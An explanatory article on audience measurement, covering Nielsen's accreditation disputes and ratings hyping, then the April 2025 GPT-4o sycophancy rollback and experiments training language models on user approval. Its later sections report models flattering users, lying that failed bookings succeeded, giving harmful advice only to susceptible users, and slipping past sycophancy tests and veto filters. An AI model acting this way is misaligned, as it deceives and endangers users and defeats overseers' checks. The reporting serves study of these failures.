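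The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile been comparing the three main services' fieldwork with their claims about it. In December 1962 it ordered Nielsen, Pulse and the parent company of the American Research Bureau (later called Arbitron) to stop misrepresenting the accuracy of their figures, but it did not require them to produce better ratings. Paul Rand Dixon, a former chairman of the commission, said the orders were meant to make the services explain their methods in enough detail for buyers to judge what the figures were worth.

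Harris's public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, and their 30 days of testimony exposed shoddy work and weak controls. In May 1963 the broadcasters' association proposed a Broadcast Rating Council to audit and accredit the services, and the council began work the next year. In January 1966 Harris's subcommittee advised against government regulation because it thought effective regulation by the industry would be better. It also gave its own investigation most of the credit for recent improvements. The subcommittee was praising itself, but the timing supports its claim. The industry had failed to organise an independent check in the thirteen years after Breyer's advertisement, then proposed one within three months of the first hearing.

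### What the auditors do

The council, now called the Media Rating Council, lists its three duties in *History of MRC* as setting minimum standards, accrediting services and auditing them through independent accounting firms. Its director, George Ivie, turns away other companies that offer to do the audits, according to Next TV's *Built With Accuracy in Mind*.

Ivie explained the audit process at a July 2005 Senate hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1372, the FAIR Ratings Act* (2011). Auditors examine how a service chooses and recruits its sample, and how closely the sample matches the population. They test the meters, diaries or interviews, then check how staff edit the data and calculate the ratings. They also check what the service tells its customers about response rates, adjustments and errors. At the time, a typical report was 150 to 300 pages long. A committee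 of researchers from the council's member companies reads the report and recommends whether to accredit the service, and the full board decides.

Each rating service pays for its own audit, but the council hires the auditors. The council's other income comes from its members, who are broadcasters, advertising agencies and other users of ratings. Rating services can't join. In 2005 every member paid the same $10,500 a year, so a large network could not gain influence by paying more. Beville estimated that the whole system cost about $500,000 a year in the 1980s, or roughly 0.3 per cent of what the industry spent on ratings.

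Beville credited the audits with more accurate interviewing, better records, tighter security, clearer accounts of methods and better estimates of sampling error. Rating services told the council that the greatest benefit was psychological, because employees worked more carefully when an auditor might check the results. Beville's judgment is informed by his service on the council, but he gives no error rates from before and after the audits began.

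Nielsen's introduction of local people meters offers better evidence. In Boston, the first city, the council refused accreditation after an audit in 2001 and 2002. Nielsen made the changes the council recommended and won accreditation about nine months after the first audit. In New York in 2004, auditors found that Nielsen had recorded the wrong race or origin for some homes. Too many homes also failed to supply usable data, and the failure rate varied across groups. The council withheld accreditation twice, then granted it conditionally in October, once the failure rate had fallen and Nielsen had produced a credible plan to correct its records.

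The campaigners who accused Nielsen that year of undercounting minorities could see only that some programmes' ratings had fallen, while the auditors could examine the panel and identify faults that Nielsen could repair.

### Ratings without a seal of approval

The council could not stop Nielsen from selling the New York ratings. Nielsen launched the service on 3 June 2004, a week after the council's committee had voted to withhold accreditation. It then launched services in Chicago, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Washington before their audits were complete. Nielsen had also failed twice to win accreditation for its ratings of Hispanic viewing in Los Angeles. It withdrew that service from the audit process and continued to sell it.

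Arbitron also introduced its portable meter in many cities without accreditation. Its binding commitments on how it sampled minority listeners came from settlements with state attorneys general.

Secrecy also makes an audit less useful. The council's members sign non-disclosure agreements, and unless the service and the auditors consent, the council can announce only whether it has granted, denied, suspended or withdrawn accreditation. Ivie defended this as a way to protect trade secrets, and a company might well refuse to open its records on other terms. But when a service fails, an advertiser outside the council can't learn from the announcement whether its ratings are wrong by 1 per cent or 20, or whose viewing it has missed.

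The auditors check how a service counts its audience, but they don't consider what ratings do to programmes.

### Should accreditation be compulsory?

Conrad Burns, a Montana senator who had once run a broadcasting network, introduced a bill in 2005 that would have forced Nielsen to accept the council's changes if Nielsen's ratings fell below minimum standards. Nielsen had no rival in television ratings, and Burns told the Senate Commerce Committee that customers with serious doubts about the company had nowhere else to go.

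Susan Whiting, Nielsen's chief executive, replied that compulsory accreditation would greatly slow innovation, because a new competitor would have to run an expensive service without revenue until the council approved it. She also feared that the council's members would use it to protect themselves from smaller stations and channels. BET and TV One, two cable channels aimed at Black viewers, opposed the legislation.

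Whiting had an obvious interest in defeating the bill, but broadcasters could well have abused a veto. Established stations stood to lose ratings when meters replaced diaries. With the power to block a new meter, they could have cited its genuine technical faults to justify keeping an older method whose faults suited them.

Ivie wanted each new service to complete an audit and disclose its likely effect on the ratings before it went on sale. Buyers could then decide whether to use it. He, too, did not want a blanket ban on unaccredited services. Whiting said at the hearing that Nielsen had already agreed to an audit before every future launch, and she accepted the council's proposed code of conduct in principle. Congress did not pass the bill.

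In 1984, a California state senator had also tried to regulate TvQ, the survey of how much people liked programmes and performers. His bill would have restricted the use of surveys in casting unless their samples were representative. It failed, but Beville reports that TvQ speeded up changes to its sample to reflect ethnic groups more accurately. In these cases, as in 1963, companies improved their practices when legislators threatened to regulate them, and they probably would not have done so as quickly without the threat.

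### What happened when Nielsen lost accreditation

In September 2021 the council suspended accreditation for Nielsen's national and local television ratings. Networks had complained that Nielsen undercounted their viewers during the pandemic, when it was hard to maintain a panel that depended on people answering the door. AdExchanger reports that networks and agencies turned away from Nielsen and promised to start using other audience measurements to buy and sell advertising. The national panel regained its accreditation in 2023.

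The suspension damaged Nielsen's position but did not end its dominance. In March 2026, MediaPost's *MRC Blows Whistle On Nielsen Big Data + Snafu* still described Nielsen as the default currency for annual television advertising negotiations, although buyers and sellers were also using alternatives.

By then Nielsen had a new national service that combined its panel with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions. TV Technology's *MRC Accredits Nielsen’s Big Data + Panel National TV Measurement* reports that the service covers 45 million households and 75 million devices. Like the early household meters, a set-top box can't record who is watching, so Nielsen has to estimate viewers' ages and sexes with a model, however many homes the service covers.

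The council accredited the service in January 2025. Ivie said in MediaPost's *MRC Completes Nielsen Process* that the service was the first accredited hybrid of its kind to include estimates for individual people. By September the council was reviewing it again. Marketing Brew (2026) reports that the council wanted the service to represent demographic groups more accurately and change its weighting, but put off its decision several times.

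In March 2026 the Media Rating Council publicly raised concerns about Nielsen's national Big Data + Panel service. It reported that average impressions among people aged 25 to 54 had fallen by more than 10 per cent between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, according to TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service*. It also questioned how well the panel represented the public. The fall alone doesn't prove an error, because people may have been watching less. But the council found enough problems to name four priorities for Nielsen. The council's *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (2026) says they include an independent source for population estimates, a more accurate model of who was watching, and simpler weighting.

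Radio & Television Business Report's *Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Retains MRC OK* says that Nielsen had addressed all four concerns by late May and kept its accreditation. The service stayed accredited throughout, as the Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026) emphasised in March, so an advertiser who relied on accreditation alone would have had no warning of the concerns for more than a year. Still, the auditors kept examining the service after they approved it, and Nielsen changed its methods in response.

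Nielsen's radio ratings did worse. In July 2026, Nielsen put the accreditation of its radio diaries on hiatus for six months while it revised its methods (MediaPost, *Nielsen Audio Updating Methods, Puts Diary Accreditation On Hiatus*, 2026). In October, the Media Rating Council revoked the portable meter's accreditation in Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and denied it in 18 other markets (Jacobson, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*, 2026). These decisions could affect television too. *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (MediaPost, 2026) notes that Nielsen had come to rely on the portable meter for its national estimates of how many people watch a set together.

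Television buyers now have more alternatives than in 2005. In 2023 broadcasters and OpenAP, an advertising company, formed a joint industry committee that certifies rating services as ready for trading. MediaPost's *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'* (2026) reports that three of Nielsen's competitors received certification for 2026 to 2028. According to Daily Research News, both bodies acknowledge that the new committee's process is faster and less rigorous than the council's audits. Competition lets dissatisfied customers switch services, but it also lets a rating service seek approval from the less rigorous body.

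### Longer surveys and daily meters

The simplest remedy for hyping is to survey more weeks. If a month of contests raises a station's rating from 8 to 10, a twelve-week survey that includes that month reports

(4 × 10 + 8 × 8) ÷ 12 ≈ 8.7.

An advertiser who pays by the rating point would pay about 8 per cent too much, instead of 25 per cent under a four-week survey. To get the full benefit, the station would have to run the contests for twelve weeks, at three times the cost.

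Arbitron began lengthening its radio surveys from four weeks to twelve in 1982. It could spread the same number of diaries over the longer period, so it didn't need a larger sample. Beville thought the change made it harder for stations to sustain special efforts to raise their ratings, such as contests, but gave no count of contests before and after. A station would have to keep up these efforts three times as long to cover a whole survey, which is a good reason to think the change helped, though it doesn't show by how much.

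Local television stations resisted the same idea. In 1976 a committee of the Advertising Research Foundation proposed spreading the sweeps diaries across the year, with a four-week report before the usual November sweep and then three quarterly reports. Stations objected to higher costs, slower results and the loss of weekly figures. They also opposed local meters in several large cities and July surveys, which a station has little reason to pay for if its audience shrinks that month. Beville adds that the stations were unhappy about giving buyers new data to use in bargaining over prices.

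Some people suggested keeping the survey dates secret. But too many people had to prepare for a survey for the dates to stay secret, and if only some stations learned them, those stations would have an unfair advantage.

Daily metering goes further, because buyers can see ratings for ordinary weeks as well as sweeps weeks. Beville expected the incentive for sensational sweeps features to fade quickly if services surveyed all 52 weeks. But the networks, which Nielsen already measured all year, still hyped the sweeps to help their local affiliates.

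The sweeps, the weeks in which viewers kept diaries, remained important to affiliates even after household meters arrived. By 1985 eleven large markets had meters that could report every day, but stations still needed diaries for their viewers' age and sex. People meters later supplied those details continuously in the largest cities. The industry kept the sweeps even after Nielsen retired its last television diaries in 2018.

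It is unclear whether stations hyped any less under people meters. A good test would compare sweeps newscasts and promotions in cities that had just received people meters with those in cities still using diaries. Abdul's comparison of a sweeps week with an ordinary one in Chicago doesn't test this, because all the stations were measured under the same system.

Continuous measurement also did nothing to stop other kinds of gaming, such as retitling newscasts or timing advertising breaks to suit the quarter-hour rule.

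### Warnings that buyers ignored

From 1976 to 1979 the Advertising Research Foundation's committee published an index that buyers could use to correct for hyping by the networks. For each half-hour of each evening, the index gave a network's national rating during the sweep as a percentage of its usual rating in the weeks before. If the index for a Sunday film was 125, a buyer could divide a local station's rating of 10 by 1.25 and plan on a rating of 8.

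The index covered only the networks' evening programmes, so it couldn't correct for a station's own news series. But it was easy to use and addressed a known problem. The committee dropped it after a survey showed that the agencies receiving it weren't using it.

Rating services also printed notes about unusual contests and promotions, mostly in their radio reports. They usually learned about these from a competing station and then checked with the station running them. Beville found no strong evidence that buyers gave the notes much attention. The notes were less useful than the index, because a buyer who knows that a station gave away a car still doesn't know how many rating points to subtract.

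In 1963 the staff of Harris's subcommittee had proposed another kind of warning, publishing each rating as a range, so that a 10 might appear as 8 to 12. Television Digest (1963) reported arguments for and against the idea. Chris Rashbaum, who directed research for a company that sold airtime, supported it because buyers always treated an 8.3 as much better than an 8.2, although the true figure could be lower. Opponents replied that calculating the range assumed a true probability sample, in which every home has a known chance of selection, and no service had one. They also expected stations to advertise the top of the range.

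An official of the American Research Bureau had seen ratings reported as ranges at Teleque, a western affiliate in the company's early days. Advertising agencies often bought time at the low end of the range, then justified the purchase to their clients by quoting the high end.

This story may also explain why agencies neglected the index. They were spending their clients' money, and the clients judged them partly by how many rating points they delivered. An agency that corrected an inflated rating would have made its own purchase look worse. The agencies' interests therefore differed somewhat from those of the companies paying for the advertisements, and they may have had less reason to police the ratings than other buyers would.

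### Changing who pays

A broadcaster that doesn't sell advertising has less to gain from a large audience. The BBC has relied on a licence fee for its domestic services, and subscription channels rely on households that decide each month whether to keep paying. These broadcasters still measured their audiences because they needed to know whether anyone was watching, but a programme with a small audience did not automatically bring in less money. For many years the BBC interviewed 2,500 people a day about their viewing and listening, and both American public television and the subscription channel HBO bought Nielsen's ratings.

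*Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran et al., 2009) compared the news and public knowledge in four countries. Public broadcasters were strong in Denmark and Finland, Britain had a mixed system, and American television was mostly commercial. The Danes and Finns knew the most about public affairs. About 20 per cent of them could not identify the Kyoto agreement as a treaty on climate change, compared with 39 per cent of British people and 62 per cent of Americans.

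These countries also differ in their schools, size and politics, so how they fund television may explain only part of the gap. Stuart Soroka and colleagues reduced this problem in *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013) by comparing viewers within each of six countries. They found that watching public television news generally increased people's knowledge of current affairs more than watching commercial news did. The benefit was greater where the broadcaster was more independent of the government and received more of its money from the public. People who already follow politics may prefer public news. The researchers tried to adjust for this but could not assign people to channels at random.

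Italy provides something closer to an experiment because Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, reached some towns earlier than others in the 1980s. This makes it easier to separate the network's effect from that of Italian society as a whole. Mediaset at first offered almost nothing but entertainment. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found that people who had early access to it as children grew up to be less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded. But Mediaset added to the channels people already had, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if an existing commercial station had switched to licence-fee funding.

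Together these studies are fairly good evidence that how a country organises television affects what people learn from it. They provide less evidence about subscription, which might help programmes that a small audience loves but also shuts out people who can't afford it.

### Requiring programmes for children

Regulators can also require particular programmes without changing the incentive. The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the Federal Communications Commission to consider, when renewing a television station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs. The law set no minimum number of hours. Some stations claimed that cartoons such as *The Jetsons* and *The Flintstones* met the requirement.

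In 1996 the commission adopted a guideline of three hours a week. To count, a programme had to have education as a significant purpose, last at least half an hour and appear regularly between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Short items shown before dawn no longer counted, but stations still decided which of their programmes were educational.

Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos assessed the results in *Educationally/Insufficient?* (2008), a report for the advocacy group Children Now. They rated 13 per cent of the episodes they examined highly educational, 23 per cent minimally educational and the rest in between. In 2007, Univision agreed to pay $24 million after its stations counted a soap opera as educational programming for children.

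The three-hour guideline secured regular time for programmes that commercial stations might otherwise have dropped. But it also gave stations a new target, which they could meet without teaching children very much. An educational programme is much harder to define than a rigged quiz, which Congress banned in 1960. The commission relaxed the children's rules in 2019.

### The reforms compared

| Reform | Target | Result | Strength of evidence |
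|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission orders, 1962 | Exaggerated claims of accuracy | Services explained their methods more fully | Moderate, because audits began soon afterwards |
| Outside audits, from 1964 | Careless work and hidden faults | Nielsen repaired faults in Boston, New York and its national service, but sold some ratings without accreditation | Fairly strong for particular repairs, weaker for accuracy overall |
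| Compulsory accreditation, proposed in 2005 | Sale of substandard ratings | Congress did not pass it, but Nielsen promised audits before launch | No direct test |
| Twelve-week radio surveys, from 1982 | Hyping | A month of contests counted for a third as much | Strong arithmetic, little evidence on stations' behaviour |
| Daily metering | Hyping | Buyers could see ordinary weeks, but the sweeps survived | Weak on whether hyping declined |
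| Correction index, 1976 to 1979 | Hyping by networks | Agencies did not use it | Fairly strong, from a survey of the agencies |
| Notes on contests | Hyping by radio stations | Buyers seem to have paid little attention | Weak, mainly Beville's judgement |
| Ratings as ranges, proposed in 1963 | False precision | Single figures remained standard | Weak on what ranges would have done, mainly the Teleque anecdote |
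| Licence-fee or other public funding | Dependence on large audiences | Viewers of public news generally knew more about current affairs | Moderate, with large differences between countries |
| Children's programming rules, from 1990 | Neglect of educational programmes | Stations scheduled regular hours, but many programmes taught little | Fairly strong on evasion, weaker on what children learned |

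## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on thumbs-up data?

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed, but OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time, and the older version it restored was also sycophantic.

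### How OpenAI built and tested the update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. The April 2025 changes included fresher data and better use of feedback and of the model's memory of earlier conversations. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

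*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

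The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test could not fill this gap. It compared how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks each version received, so OpenAI was partly judging HH by the same signal used to train it. If flattery drew thumbs-up clicks in training, it would probably draw them in the test too.

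Staff also tested each candidate by talking to it, which the company calls a vibe check. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave a milder account on 2 May, saying that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the company still seems to have had a more specific warning than it admitted in public.

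OpenAI launched HH anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious behaviour by the model, including validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

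By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. To limit the damage, that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### What caused the flattery?

OpenAI stated as fact that it had added the thumbs signal, that the tests had looked good and that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts. It was less certain why the model had changed. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

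A small calculation shows how changes that seem harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose that a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the totals are

- candid: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7;
- flattering: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3.

Training therefore favours the candid answer. Now suppose that each of three changes moves 10 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to approval. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead, by 7.4 to 6.6. With all three, the primary signal has 60 per cent of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI disclosed neither its real weights nor what the primary signal measured. But the example shows why testing each change separately might not have revealed the problem,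 even if the tests had checked for sycophancy.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further explanations from other OpenAI staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, said the company hadn't used enough "nuance" in incorporating feedback. OpenAI also found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

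Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that its training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This is consistent with the company's public account, and people inside OpenAI could see data that outsiders couldn't. However, neither account describes the obvious test, which would be to retrain the model with every change except the thumbs signal and see how much of the flattery remained. Researchers have since run experiments that change one signal at a time, and these are better evidence about the effect of approval itself.

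The thumbs signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, before the update that introduced the signal. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI chose GG over an earlier version because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

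GG may still have learned to flatter from another form of user approval. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, so users liked GPT-4o for something those tests didn't measure. That could have been flattery, or it could have been clearer writing or a more pleasant manner, both of which have some value.

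### Good figures and an editor's doubts

OpenAI's approval figures seem to have correctly measured whether users liked HH, but they didn't show whether its answers were accurate or good for those users. People in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and returned more often, so they probably did like it. The sample may also have been a problem, since only a small number of users took part in the test, although neither account suggests that they were unusual.

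It is not clear that most users came to dislike HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, but vocal users may be as unrepresentative as the people who wrote to radio stations. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend but did not say that the proportion of thumbs-up clicks had fallen. It said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Perhaps people enjoyed the praise until they saw ChatGPT giving it to everyone.

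OpenAI's testers did not deny that users would like HH, but they were worried about the reasons users would like it. A television scheduler would face a similar problem if a new programme got excellent overnight ratings but an experienced editor said that something about it seemed wrong. The scheduler might trust the ratings because they come from many homes, while the editor is one person whose taste may be peculiar. Beville would have sympathised, since he suspected that critics mostly wanted to impose their own taste. But if the editor thinks the programme is misleading its viewers, a large audience does not address that concern.

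This doesn't mean testers should always overrule the figures. OpenAI did not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and the news directors in Belt and Just's research seem to have misjudged their viewers for years. But a few days' delay to write a test for sycophancy would have done little harm compared with the risk of giving a faulty model to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later said releasing the update was the wrong decision and promised to let testers' doubts block a launch.

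In early 2023 OpenAI had also hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025 the proportion of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

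A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the practice by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful enough. Robert Sarnoff made much the same argument for television ratings in the 1960s. Her argument has the same weakness as his, because a person may return to an assistant every day out of loneliness or because it keeps encouraging a delusion.

### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits go further and accuse OpenAI of deliberately making ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people talking to it. No court has ruled on these allegations.

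The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into longer conversations, which gave the company more training data and sold more subscriptions. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy by itself, because the right answer to many questions is yes. The case of one user, Allan Brooks, is stronger evidence. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. These findings strongly suggest that the assistant was sycophantic with Brooks, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI intended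 it to be.

Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who killed herself in July 2025. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT responded appropriately when Carrier first mentioned suicide in 2024, and that later updates, including the one in April 2025, made it more sycophantic and deepened her attachment to it. But the complaint's first example of the new tone, in which ChatGPT assured Carrier that she was not to blame for a quarrel, dates from 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing HH. Its most serious examples come from that summer, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. If the allegations are true, they are mainly evidence against the versions that OpenAI kept.

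The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in April 2025, do not blame sycophancy alone. They also allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before his death, according to Ostrovsky (2025). That would be a separate decision from training on users' approval.

In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, so the lawsuits should not count as eight independent investigations.

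The reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries supports the narrower charge that OpenAI released HH after some of its staff had warned about the flattery, and did so partly because people came back to HH more often. A company can make that choice without anyone wanting the model to flatter people, just as Revlon could demand higher ratings without asking how the producers would get them. Internal documents might show whether OpenAI intended more. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on both user engagement and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

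### Why some users wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. The child advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend.

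Users protested so strongly when OpenAI suddenly withdrew GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying subscribers. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He called the sudden withdrawal a mistake. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, some users tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

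OpenAI (2026) justified the second withdrawal by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure probably understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, who had to select it in place of the default. A cable programme has the same disadvantage when a rating service calculates its audience as a percentage of all homes, including those without cable. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, so even 0.1 per cent is at least 200,000 people.

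The protests are good evidence that some people cared a great deal about GPT-4o, which neither a thumbs-up nor a daily count of users could have shown. They are weaker evidence that GPT-4o was good for those people. Some subscribers told OpenAI that they used it to develop creative ideas, and it may have suited them better, as they believed. Others may have missed it because it agreed with them. A person who depends on an assistant will be upset to lose it whether it was helping or harming them. The protesters' dislike of GPT-5 is equally hard to interpret, since it differed from GPT-4o in many ways and OpenAI had given them little time to adjust.

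An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT is another reason not to treat heavy use as proof that users benefit. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Like the heavy television viewers whom Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi studied, they may have been lonelier to begin with.

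In October 2025 Turley told OpenAI's employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI later said that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so their preferences affected far more people than the 0.1 per cent who still chose the old model.

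## What do experiments show about training on user approval?

Experiments that train a model mainly on user approval, or change only the weight given to approval, are better evidence of the effect of approval itself than OpenAI's April 2025 update, which changed several things at once. In simulations, this kind of training has taught models to lie to users and encourage them to harm themselves. Companies have reported milder changes with real users. Models also learn sycophancy in stages of training that don't use anyone's approval, so thumbs-up data can't fully explain it.

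### Training a model to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The model talked with users simulated by another language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The method needs only a good or bad mark for each conversation, so a developer could run it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

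They tried it in four settings:

- **Therapy:** Users described a temptation, such as drugs, violence or theft, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The trained model told a chef who had promised to stay clean after a heroin overdose that "a small hit" before a critic's visit was a great idea.
- **Bookings:** The booking software returned an error that users couldn't see. The model learned to announce that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk people out of the trip.
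- **Risky decisions:** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.
- **Politics:** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. It praised Stalin to someone who had asked whether violence was sometimes necessary.

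Before this training, the model did almost none of these things, apart from giving some bad advice about risky decisions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, since many people who ask for help with an addiction would appreciate honest advice. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users susceptible. Each conversation included notes about the user, like those an assistant with a memory might keep, and the notes gave susceptible users different character traits from the rest. The model learned to behave well with most users and to save its harmful advice for the susceptible ones.

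In one comparison, a user called Mateo twice sends the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model offers to help him explore the causes of his anger. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive. Most users gave their best ratings to honest advice, but a few gave them to flattery, so a model that could tell the two groups apart scored higher than one that treated everyone alike.

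The word "gullible" is an unusually clear clue. In further experiments, half of the users were susceptible, and they differed from the rest only in an arbitrary trait, in slight details of their opening message, or in nothing until their second message. The model could still learn whom to target, though in some versions it was a little less accurate.

### Tests and safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. On one of the sycophancy tests, where a higher score is worse, the original model scored 0.14. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored 0.13, and the booking model, which had learned to lie about reservations, scored 0.14. A standard test contains none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour, so it is unlikely to detect that behaviour. OpenAI required no test for sycophancy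 before its April 2025 launch, but a standard one might not have caught behaviour like this.

The models' reasoning was no more reliable as a warning. When the researchers let the models reason privately before answering, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but most of it consisted of distorted arguments for whatever the training had rewarded.

The first attempted fix was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But the therapy model's score on the same sycophancy test improved to 0.06, so a developer relying on that test would have thought the fix had worked.

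The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the trained model could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, vetoes could stop the model from lying about reservations, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that watching several subtitled films could be tiring. Even when the veto removed the obvious cases, the model could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

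A developer can also have another model check the training conversations for signs of trouble. This caught blatant behaviour in therapy and politics, but it could miss subtler behaviour in the other two settings. Outside researchers can't run this check unless the developer shares the conversations.

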